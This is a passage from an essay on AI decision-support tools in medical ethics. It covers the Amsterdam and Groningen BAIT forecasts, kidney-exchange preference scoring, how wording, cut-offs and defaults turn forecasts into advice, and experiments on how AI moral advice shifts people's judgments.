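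The designers also choose the options. Thoral and colleagues note that some countries and religious traditions restrict withdrawal, and suggest that a model for them could ask whether to escalate treatment instead. People may also want an option that commits them to neither side. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) observes that they often avoid a definite choice when the considerations are closely balanced. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore let participants flip a coin between two patients, which also helps identify the differences that participants regard as significant. The trial week gave the Amsterdam doctors a partial way to hold back, but the Groningen experts had to pick surgery or comfort care, so their answers would not have shown whether they were torn or certain.

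### Patient values as a yes-or-no item

A patient's values enter the Amsterdam model only through an item on whether the patient or family considers future physical disability "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable". For the 70-year-old, changing that answer alone raised the forecast for withdrawal from about 25% to about 77%.

Most people would want the patient's values to have a large effect, but that effect depends on an answer that will fit many families poorly. "Possibly acceptable" has to cover both a patient who would put up with almost anything to stay alive and one whose daughter said "maybe, I don't know". The form has no option for cases where the patient and family disagree, or where nobody knows what the patient would want. It also covers only physical disability, so it cannot record that a patient could live with a wheelchair but dreads losing her memory.

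The Amsterdam model could have included a third level, "unsure". If doctors gave it half the weight of "most likely unacceptable", the forecast for withdrawal with a hesitant family would be about 53%, instead of 25% or 77%. This figure is only a calculation, because nobody tested that answer with the doctors. The Groningen form does have three levels for the parents' preferences, and it lets the user mark any fact as unknown, which the model treats as neutral. The Amsterdam coding is likely to be worst for patients who arrive unconscious and without relatives, because the doctor has to guess an answer that can shift the forecast between 25% and 77%.

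### Public preferences in a kidney exchange

The same steps can feed public opinion into an algorithm that allocates organs. Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps among such pairs, so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. The algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the algorithm needs a way to choose between them.

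In the US, a committee sets the priorities for kidney exchange. As a proof of concept, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, took them from the public instead. They asked 100 online participants which features of patients should and should not count. Of the answers in favour, 80 concerned age, 53 concerned health behaviour such as drinking, 44 concerned general health, and 18 concerned dependents. The researchers kept the top three, which excluded dependents even though only five answers had opposed counting them. They had also mentioned age as an example in the instructions, which they admit probably raised its total.

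Next they reduced each feature to two values: aged 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That gives eight patient profiles. Another 289 participants chose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. In this model, the probability that people prefer profile *i* to profile *j* is:

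P(*i* over *j*) = score of *i* ÷ (score of *i* + score of *j*)

The young, healthy patient who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission has a score of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236), or 81%, of people would choose the first patient over the second. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer has a score of 0.003.

The algorithm used the scores only to break ties, so they could never reduce the number of transplants in a round. In five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. But with them, patients with the most popular profile received a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. A preference against heavy drinkers therefore lowered some drinkers' chances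 of a match substantially and others' very little, depending on blood type, and no one had asked the participants about that difference.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers to take part, and whoever makes the judgments to have expert advice, for example on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. They also found that the size of the scores hardly mattered as long as the order of the profiles stayed the same, so the order is what matters for a patient.

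### Averages, lotteries and moral groups

A single ranking settles every such tie the same way, including ties on which the participants disagreed. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give minority views some influence by estimating the distribution of people's weights instead of one score per profile. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that distribution and uses it to rank possible recipients of the donor's kidney.

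On average, recipients came 3.24th out of eight in the ranking drawn for their donor, compared with 3.66th under the fixed scores and 4.06th with no priorities. This improvement is not very strong evidence for the method, because the algorithm was designed to do well on the same rankings that Freedman used to measure it. One might also object that a patient's chances should not depend on whose moral view is drawn. But the fixed ranking is uncomfortable too, because patients with the least popular profile lose every tie with a patient who has a different profile.

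A percentage forecast can also rest on weights that no doctor in the pool uses. Suppose half the doctors give great weight to age and the other half give it none. A model with one set of weights will give age a moderate weight.

One remedy is a latent class model. It assumes that the population contains a few groups with different weights, and it estimates the weights and the size of each group together, without anyone having to say which group they belong to. The forecast is then:

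P(option) = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × P(option) within the group)

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, modelled the choices of 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport schemes. The schemes raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. The model divided the commuters into three groups. About 14% seemed to care only about tax, 65% cared about all four consequences and most of all about injuries, and 22% cared mainly about travel time. The groups' weights for travel time were −0.12, −0.33 and −1.72. A model with a single group gives a weight of −0.52, which describes none of the three groups well.

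Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for society, one with a single group and one with three. The systems disagreed about only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7%. This is not very surprising, because the second system recombines the groups in proportion to their size, so the largest group has the most influence. The separate groups are probably more useful when somebody can see them. A doctor who learned that one group of colleagues would withdraw because of the patient's age, while another gave age little weight, could ask herself which group she agreed with. She couldn't do that if she saw only the figure of 25% for withdrawal.

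Using latent classes also involves value choices. A standard statistical criterion favoured four or more groups, but Martinho and colleagues stopped at three because more would have been hard to interpret, and this may have hidden a distinctive view held by some commuters. The researchers also adapted a theory of moral uncertainty that weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct. They replaced that likelihood with the share of people who hold the view, which is much easier to measure but doesn't show whether the view is correct. A view held by 14% of people therefore gets 14% of the influence, however good the reasons for it are.

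Chorus, who also helped to develop BAIT, later co-wrote a broader warning about discrete choice models of moral choices. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) write that these models will probably produce wrong results and misguided policy advice, because they consider only some characteristics of moral decision-making.

### Correcting the people in the pool

All the models so far use people's choices uncorrected, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct them first. They cite Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Similarly, the two researchers would like an AI to predict how people would allocate kidneys if they were informed, rational and impartial.

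Researchers start by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this editing "can allow bias to creep in", so they ask new participants to check the list. This sorts the features into those that people see as relevant, those they see as irrelevant and those that are controversial. Next, participants choose between patients whose features conflict, and a model learns from those choices how much weight each participant gives each feature.

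The corrections come last, with a different procedure for each kind of error:

- For ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their judgments change. The model can then predict what a poorly informed person would have said with more information.
- For confusion, they vary the number of features that participants see. If someone gives a feature great weight when there are nine features but not when there are three, the extra detail may have confused her. It may also have given her a good reason to see the feature differently, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that the two are hard to tell apart.
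- For bias, they hide features such as race and religion from the participants. Because other facts, such as a postcode, can reveal a hidden feature, they also check whether, for example, black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define a biased judgment as one that results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that *should not* affect it. Applying the second part of this definition requires first deciding whether a feature should matter, which is a moral question. They answer it largely by survey. This works well enough for race, wealth and religion, which nearly all their participants wanted to exclude, but not for mental health, criminal record or number of dependents, on which participants were divided. The designers must either let criminal record prevent some former prisoners from getting kidneys or overrule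 the people who think it matters.

A majority can also share a bias. Almost all the participants accepted age as a relevant feature, and age was among the strongest influences on the Amsterdam doctors. The procedure would leave age in, so it would not help someone who regards the use of age as prejudice against old people.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they aren't imposing outside standards, because people already criticise one another for being ignorant, confused or biased. This is a good reply about ignorance, since a surgeon who discovers she has misread a patient's chart will want to change her mind. Even so, researchers must choose which facts to provide, and different true facts can change judgments in different ways. Learning about inherited risks of alcoholism might make participants more lenient towards drinkers, while learning about relapse might make them stricter.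 The reply is weaker about bias, because people who oppose bias can still disagree about whether a particular feature counts as bias.

A corrected forecast is also less purely descriptive than the Amsterdam percentage, because it predicts judgments that nobody has made and depends on the designers' view of what good judgment requires.

### What feedback from the experts changes

BAIT's makers show the estimated weights to the experts and refine the model in response to their comments, although the method has no formal correction step. Vierhout argues that this gradually changes what the model contains. At first, the weights reflect whatever influenced the experts, whether or not they would approve of it. If skin colour turned out to have influenced their choices, they would find that unacceptable and would probably adjust their judgments until it no longer did. After several rounds, the factors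 in the model would be the reasons that experts are willing to give. Influences that are hard to put into words, such as experience or cultural norms, would still be missing.

Vierhout also replies that the experts may really have improved their moral thinking. If BAIT helps doctors notice and overcome a racial prejudice, that is a benefit.

The doctors' judgment improves if they stop responding to skin colour. If the designers only delete the field for skin colour, doctors may go on responding to it in real cases, and it could still affect how they fill in other fields, such as estimated parental capacities. Neither the Amsterdam form nor the Groningen form has a field for skin colour, so neither choice experiment could have revealed this prejudice.

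Vierhout offers no evidence that experts have changed their judgments in this way, but one detail from Amsterdam partly fits the argument. After the pilot, the doctors discussed the first model in plenary meetings, and their comments shaped the final list of criteria. Doctors had said that the expected length of stay would influence them, yet it had no detectable effect on their choices in the final experiment. Thoral and colleagues kept it on the form anyway, partly to reflect clinical judgement.

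This did little harm to the forecast. Because the weights come from choices, length of stay received a weight close to zero, and switching it for the 70-year-old changes each share by only about one percentage point. Removing a factor that did influence the doctors would be more serious, because the experiment could no longer detect its influence.

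## How wording, cut-offs and defaults turn a forecast into advice

Several hospitals could run the same model on the same patient and present the result to their doctors differently. One might show only a percentage, another might convert it into a recommendation, and a third might tick the most popular option in advance. The doctors might then reach different conclusions about what to do.

### "Would have decided" and "advise"

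The Amsterdam tool estimates how many intensive care doctors "would have decided" to continue life support. The output of the Groningen tool for premature babies is worded "*x* percentage of experts advise laparotomy for this patient" (a laparotomy is an operation to open the abdomen).

Advising, unlike deciding, means telling someone else what they should do, so a doctor who reads that 91% of experts advise surgery may feel that the experts are talking to her. The verb suits the choice experiment, in which doctors chose what to recommend, but the present tense suits it less well, because those doctors judged invented cases and have never heard of this baby. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that the 91% in their example is the probability that a randomly chosen participant "would recommend performing surgery on a patient with this profile". A more accurate wording, though one that few designers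 would put on a screen, would be "we estimate that 91% of the 62 doctors who judged invented cases would recommend surgery for a baby with these characteristics".

People who work with BAIT also describe its forecasts as advice. *The Human in Command* (Yildiz, 2021), a master's thesis written with Councyl, repeatedly calls the percentage "advice". Verhoeven and colleagues write that four babies had surgery "while the model recommended" comfort care. The national model had predicted that between 70.5% and 87.8% of experts would advise surgery for those four.

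### An experiment on "should"

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the effect of removing the word "should" from an AI display. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

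Some participants decided without AI. Others saw either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Each display came from either an unbiased language model or one trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The table shows how much a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that participants did so. A factor of 1 means no effect, and a factor of 2.82 would raise a 50% chance of calling the police to 74%.

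| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and the gap for Muslim men was similar. Neither gap was detectable with the biased flags.

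This is good evidence that wording matters. The instructions had already linked violence to the police, so anyone who trusted the model had the same reason to call them under either display, yet the flag had much less influence. The result is less certain for clinicians with the unbiased model, because the margins of error for the two displays overlap, and the flag still had some effect there. A flag also differs from BAIT's output because it describes only the man in crisis, while BAIT's percentage describes how many professionals would take a particular action.

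### Colours and blanks

Both BAIT tools colour the facts that the doctor has entered. In the Amsterdam tool, green marks facts that favour continuing, red marks facts that favour stopping, and a stronger colour means a larger effect. In the Groningen tool, green favours surgery and red counts against it. The colours help a doctor question how the tool weighs each fact. For example, if the deepest red is on the patient's age, she can ask whether age should matter that much.

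Red and green also suggest stop and go, or danger and safety. In both tools, green goes with the more aggressive treatment. A doctor who glances at a mostly red screen might take it as a warning against treating the patient, when the colours only show which way each fact moves the forecast. Blue and orange would have weaker associations of this kind. Neither team compared colour schemes, so the colours may make no difference in practice.

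Missing facts are harder to notice because the Groningen model treats them as neutral and still gives a single percentage. Experts might not treat them as neutral and might, for example, refuse to give any advice until they had seen a brain scan.

For one of the 40 babies in Verhoeven and colleagues' study, the form listed the parents' preferences as unknown. But according to the hospital's records, the parents had said they did not want their child to suffer, and the doctors suspected that surgery would cause disproportionate suffering. The baby received comfort care. The local model had predicted 74.8% support for surgery and the national model 90.6%, but neither prediction took into account what the parents had said.

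### Two summaries of one forecast

The Amsterdam forecast for the invented 70-year-old was about 30% for continuing, 45% for the trial week and 25% for withdrawal. A designer who wants a single figure can add the first two and write "75% would continue, at least for a trial". Adding the last two gives "70% would not continue without a limit". Both summaries are correct, but the first sounds like support for continuing and the second like support for preparing to stop.

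Thoral and colleagues group the trial week with withdrawal on their example screen, but they merge it with continuing in a second model that has two options instead of three.

The better grouping depends on what the doctor has to decide. If the question is whether to switch off the ventilator tonight, the trial week should be grouped with continuing, because the patient stays on the ventilator either way. If the family asks whether treatment will go on for as long as it takes, the trial week should be grouped with withdrawal, because the answer is no for both. A designer who fixes one grouping for everyone will mislead some doctors. Showing all three shares avoids this and would take only a little more space.

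### Where 70% for surgery counts as advice against it

A doctor who sees a percentage still has to decide whether it is high enough. Yildiz considers a preset threshold, such as 80%, crucial to how an expert interprets the output. Without one, many users would probably assume that anything over 50% favours the option.

The cut-offs in Verhoeven and colleagues' test, below which a forecast counted as advice for comfort care, show how much depends on the boundary. Two measures describe how well a cut-off works:

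- Sensitivity is the share of the babies who had surgery for whom the model advised surgery.
- Specificity is the share of the babies who received comfort care for whom the model advised comfort care. (Verhoeven and colleagues word this definition differently, but at the cut-offs they chose it gives the same figures.)

Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, because more babies fall below it. With a cut-off of 50%, the local model's advice would have been surgery for all 20 babies who had it, since the lowest forecast among them was 59.6%. But the advice would also have been surgery for between five and ten of the 20 who received comfort care, and for at least 15 of them with the national model. The researchers therefore looked for the point where sensitivity and specificity cross. This was 76% for the local model, where the advice matched the treatment for 17 of the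 20 babies in each group, and 89% for the national model, where it matched for 16 of the 20 in each group.

A forecast of 70% therefore counts as advice for comfort care in both models, although it means that seven in ten experts would recommend surgery. One baby had a local forecast of 70.8% and received comfort care, which counted as agreement between the model and the doctors. The national forecast for the same baby was 89.6%, just above that model's cut-off, so the same decision counted as disagreement.

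Verhoeven and colleagues chose the crossing point to avoid taking sides in a moral dispute. Some people would prioritize sensitivity, to be sure of operating on babies who might do well, while others would prioritize specificity, out of concern for the babies' quality of life.

The crossing point is probably not neutral between the two errors, because equal error rates can mean unequal numbers of babies. If the local model's 15% error rate held for all 71 babies in the hospital's records who had surgery and the 20 who received comfort care, the model would advise comfort care for about 11 of those who had surgery, and surgery for three of those who received comfort care. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would probably want a lower cut-off.

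The cut-offs come from what doctors in Groningen had done with earlier babies, not from a judgment about how much agreement among experts should be enough. The display shows a percentage, but if a hospital put "comfort care advised" on the screen for every forecast below 76%, it would be presenting its own past practice as advice.

### Why people keep a default

Software can go further by making one option the default, which applies unless the doctor changes it. A hospital might pre-fill the patient's record with the most popular option. Yildiz places BAIT between levels four and seven on a standard scale of automation. At level four, the system suggests one option, and at level seven it acts and then informs the user, who can still intervene but has less time.

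A default has three advantages over the alternatives. Changing it takes effort, if only to read the other options and tick a box. People put decisions off, and the default takes effect while they do. It can also look like a recommendation, because somebody presumably chose it for a reason. Effort and delay can change what a doctor does without changing what she thinks is right, but an apparent recommendation might change both.

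In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude, and that people follow defaults partly because they read them as recommendations. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered online study with 602 Americans, repeated this work and added a condition without a default. Participants in that condition still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. If users of AI tools behave similarly, some will look for a recommendation even in a display meant to have none.

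Doctors give more than one reason for accepting a default. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat specialists after their hospital's software had lowered the default from 30 doses to 12. None had noticed the change, but ten had written prescriptions for 12 doses, and some of those ten believed they had not. Some said it was easier to accept the number than to change it, while others trusted that it was the appropriate amount.

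A default's influence may last only as long as the default does. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes a study at a hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after blood transfusions. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4% when the hospital made the test a default, then fell to 7.5% when it removed the default. If the default had convinced many doctors that the test was right, more of them would presumably have kept ordering it. The default seems to have changed what they did much more than what they believed, though some may have read its removal as a new recommendation.

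### Defaults at the end of life

*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested whether defaults influence people even when the choice is about their own death. In the study, 132 patients with incurable chest diseases filled in real advance directives, legal documents that state what treatment a person wants if they can no longer decide. One version had comfort care already ticked, another had life extension ticked, and a third had nothing ticked. Patients could cross out a ticked option and choose another.

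Of the patients who returned the form, 77% chose comfort care when it was the default, 61% when there was no default and 43% when life extension was the default. The researchers then telephoned the patients, explained the experiment, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many patients have no deep-seated preferences about such care. That is plausible, but some patients may have been reluctant to reopen the subject on the phone.

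A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), found the same pattern. Of the 264 patients who returned valid forms, 63.5% chose comfort care when it was the default, 49.5% when there was no default and 37.5% when the default was life extension. The researchers followed all the patients for a median of 18 months and detected no difference between the groups in days spent out of hospital, admissions to intensive care or place of death.

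Estimates of the average effect of defaults need some caution. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. That is large for this kind of research, but several of the studies found no significant effect and two found the reverse. Journals may also have published successful experiments more readily than failures. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) discusses two reanalyses of research on nudges, a broader category that includes defaults. Correcting for this bias brought the average effect close to zero, but the article criticises both reanalyses for treating the average as the main finding. An average over many kinds of nudge is a poor guide to any one of them, so the two trials with seriously ill patients are better evidence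 of how defaults work in medicine.

None of these experiments involved an AI forecast, so they apply to BAIT only by analogy. The patients were also choosing for themselves, while BAIT's users are professionals who make such decisions for others. The closest evidence from AI comes from interviews about writing assistants in *Reactive Writers* (2026). People often kept text the software had inserted if they broadly agreed with it, and one said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

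### Is a percentage advice?

Thoral and colleagues defend their display by saying that it shows a percentage rather than giving the majority's choice "directly as an advice to follow".

The hotline experiment supports them, because participants followed a flag much less than a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical care, also supports them. An AI summary of the relevant information did not significantly affect the accuracy of participants' diagnoses, but a summary with a recommendation improved it.

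An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is less encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Some physicians saw a single "Recommended Treatment" and others saw two or three "Options to Consider". The single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. Although the options sound much less like an instruction, they raised the share who chose one of them from 15.6% to 38.5%.

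The softer format, which showed options, did not protect the physicians from bad advice either. The AI was weak on these cases, and always following it would have produced an optimal treatment less than a third of the time in either format. Physicians who saw a single recommendation often changed a poor one to a similar but better plan, and 56.3% of their decisions were optimal, compared with 47.9% when physicians saw options, though that difference could be due to chance.

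Softer wording might even make advice more persuasive. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), one intensive care doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system". Participants thought that clinicians would be more likely to follow a recommendation worded as "options available to you" than as "you should do this". They were only predicting how they and their colleagues would respond, but the sepsis results are consistent with that prediction.

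BAIT's percentage seems closer to the sepsis options than to the hotline flag, because it refers to specific treatments. It also links them to the doctor's own colleagues, which none of these displays did. The defence is therefore weaker than the hotline experiment alone suggests. No experiment has yet given some doctors a BAIT forecast as a percentage and others the same forecast as a recommendation.

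A percentage has one clear advantage over a recommendation based on a cut-off, which is that it shows the doctor how divided the experts are. With the local Groningen cut-off, she would see the same "surgery advised" at 77% and at 99%. A forecast of 55% probably leaves her freer to disagree than a recommendation would, but at 97% she may find it harder to go against nearly all her colleagues than against a line of text that recommends surgery.

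## Whether users' moral judgments move towards the output

A doctor who reads that 91% of her colleagues would not continue life support could change her mind for several reasons. She might assume that what most doctors would do is right, or she might treat the figure as advice and follow it. If the forecast came from a model of her own earlier choices, she might accept it as a description of her values. Psychologists have studied each of these possibilities, but mostly with members of the public, and with messages quite unlike BAIT's percentage.

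### From what is common to what is right

Descriptive norms are beliefs about what most people in a group do, while injunctive norms are beliefs about what the group approves of or demands. The two can differ. For example, someone may believe that most drivers break the speed limit and that most people disapprove of speeding.

However, people often treat what is common as a guide to what is moral. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral" in a test of automatic associations. In later experiments, their participants inferred what people ought to do from what people usually do, and mixed up the two when they tried to recall them. Participants' own moral judgments also depended partly on information about how common a behaviour was. If doctors' memories work the same way, a doctor who reads that most colleagues would stop may later remember that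 most think doctors should stop.

Across nine experiments, Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, varied how common altruistic and selfish behaviour was in a model of social interaction. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common than when it was rare. They also judged common behaviour faster, which suggests that they were using a mental shortcut.

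Surveys show a similar pattern. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyses how more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. People tended to find a behaviour more justified if they thought it was common. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the influence could run the other way. For example, people who cheat on their taxes might prefer to believe that cheating is common.

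Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, trace the inference from "is" to "ought" to the way people explain what they see. When people wonder why a pattern exists, they first think of facts about the things involved, and only later, if at all, of history or circumstances. Giving roses on Valentine's Day has more to do with which flowers businesses could import in bulk in February than with how beautiful roses are, but someone who wonders about the custom will probably think of their beauty. If beauty explains the custom, roses seem the obvious choice, and that person can easily conclude that people ought to give them.

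In their first study, 122 adults read factual passages about common American habits, such as eating pizza. Those who generally preferred explanations like the one about beauty were somewhat more likely to think the habits were good or as they should be (a correlation of 0.30). In a second study, the same link appeared for typical behaviour but not for unusual behaviour, so participants were not just agreeing with everything. Tworek and Cimpian then tried to change people's explanations, for example by telling them that flowers are popular gifts because florists advertise well. They report that all five studies, with 629 adults and children, fit their account.

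A forecast could change a doctor's judgment by the same steps. She reads that only 9% of her colleagues would continue. She assumes they have a reason, and first thinks of something about the patient, such as the state of his lungs. If they find that reason sufficient, they presumably think continuing would be wrong. She has now inferred an injunctive norm from a descriptive one. She may expect her colleagues' disapproval but still disagree with them, or she may come to share their view. The forecast is normative in effect only in the second case.

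The verb "advise" on the Groningen display would save her a step.

Her explanation would also be better than the one about roses, because BAIT predicts from facts about the patient, so the patient's condition does account for much of the figure. She is likely to overlook everything else that shaped the 36 doctors' choices, including their training and the habits of their departments, none of which is on the screen. If Tworek and Cimpian are right, adding a line about who the doctors were and where they worked might make her less likely to see the figure as a verdict on the patient.

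Few people have firm moral views about pizza, so a fact about popularity could easily influence them. An experienced doctor may have much firmer views about life support. These studies make it quite likely that people generally infer "should" from "would", but they don't show how much that inference would change her judgment.

### Being told what one values

The model that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose for the transplant surgeon would describe the surgeon, not the surgeon's colleagues. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, tested whether such descriptions change people's choices. The researchers used no real model. They assigned the descriptions at random and told participants that an AI had produced them.

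The researchers recruited Americans online and asked them to choose which of two 40-year-old patients should get a kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more dependent children. The researchers measured how often each participant favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy.

In the first study, 91 participants made ten choices and then read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. They then made the same ten choices in a new order. The feedback had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants had already settled on a rule during the first ten choices. This would have been easy, because one patient always had 20 years to live and no dependents, while the other always had four dependents.

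In the second study (322 participants), the researchers made the feedback more likely to work. Participants first rated how much other features, such as race, should matter, which gave the supposed AI something to base its assessment on. They read the assessment before making their choices. It was also worded more strongly, stating that they cared *more* about one feature than about the other. A third study (369 participants) added groups who read that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows the average percentage of choices that favoured life expectancy.

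| Feedback | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The 11-point difference in the second study could be due to chance despite its size, because participants varied so much (p = 0.056). The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. In the third study, the AI's feedback about life expectancy had a smaller effect that was also not significant (p = 0.15), and the 45% in that group was no higher than the figure for people without feedback in the second study. Feedback about dependents had no detectable effect in any of the studies.

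Before making their choices, some participants in the second study also said whether they agreed with the assessment. Those who rejected the statement that they cared more about dependents then favoured life expectancy 81% of the time. This is probably because they had cared about life expectancy all along and could tell that the assessment was wrong, not because they were rebelling against the AI. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison.

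The psychologists' supposed assessment had a clear effect, raising the share from 40% to 60% (p < 0.001). This effect differed significantly from that of the same sentence under the AI's name (p = 0.01). Chan and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a psychologist's test was better evidence of what they themselves valued, or may simply have responded to the word "expert".

This matters for BAIT because its makers can attribute the same output either to software ("The model estimates 91% support for surgery") or to the doctors whose choices went into it ("91% of experts advise surgery"). If the result carries over, the second wording will influence users more, although it contains no more information about the baby.

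This may not carry over, because the psychologists were supposedly experts on the participant, not on kidneys, and their label made a difference for only one of the two features. The study is also only modest evidence about the personal model for surgeons, because its feedback was random and nobody could learn to rely on it. A real model would be right about the surgeon most of the time, so she might come to rely on it. But a surgeon who has made such decisions for years resembles the participants in the first study, who had already made up their minds.

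### Advice about pushing a stranger

Experiments on direct advice have found larger effects. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They then showed these answers to Americans who had to judge a version of the same dilemma. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong.

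Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from "a moral advisor". *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,269 participants, which also gave half of them the recommendation without its supporting argument. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

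| Source of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser (2023) | 72% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 63% | 25% |
| Moral adviser, with argument (2025) | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument (2025) | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument (2025) | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument (2025) | 77% | 23% |

In every row, most participants took whichever side the advice supported. Neither the source of the advice nor the argument made a clear difference, although in 2023 the human adviser had somewhat more influence, a difference that was close to significance (p = 0.054).

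Many participants did not realise that the advice had influenced them. In 2023, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so this difference should not have appeared if participants could discount its influence. Participants were a little more realistic about others, as 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

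The true effect may be smaller than these figures. Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, which in 2023 left 767 of 1,851. Participants who had half forgotten the advice might have guessed that it matched their own view. Those who disagreed with the advice would then have guessed wrong and been excluded, making the advice look more persuasive than it was. There was also no group without advice, so the figures show the difference between people given opposite recommendations, not how far each recommendation moved them.

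The bridge dilemma is also an unusual test, because hardly anyone has faced it and both options are terrible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in such a position welcome any advice as a way out. An exhausted doctor deciding about life support might feel the same, but someone with an easy answer would not need that help.

### Whether reasons make a difference

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. They wanted to know whether advice changes people's judgments, and how. A person may be convinced by the adviser's reasons, or she may defer, which means believing a moral claim because someone or something else says so.

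In the first study, 189 British participants judged six dilemmas after reading advice written by the language model GPT-4o, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Half the participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the other half read that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both about equally.

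The second study, with 490 participants, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants first judged a dilemma on their own. They then put questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o under another name. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. For example, it advised one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Finally, AdviceAI gave everyone normal advice on the first dilemma, and they judged that dilemma again.

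Participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the good version. Yet the two versions' advice on the dilemma influenced them about equally.

Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale. This average counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure movement towards the advice. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the adviser had been good or useless. Generous advice moved them only 6 to 11 points towards the generous option, perhaps because many participants already leaned that way.

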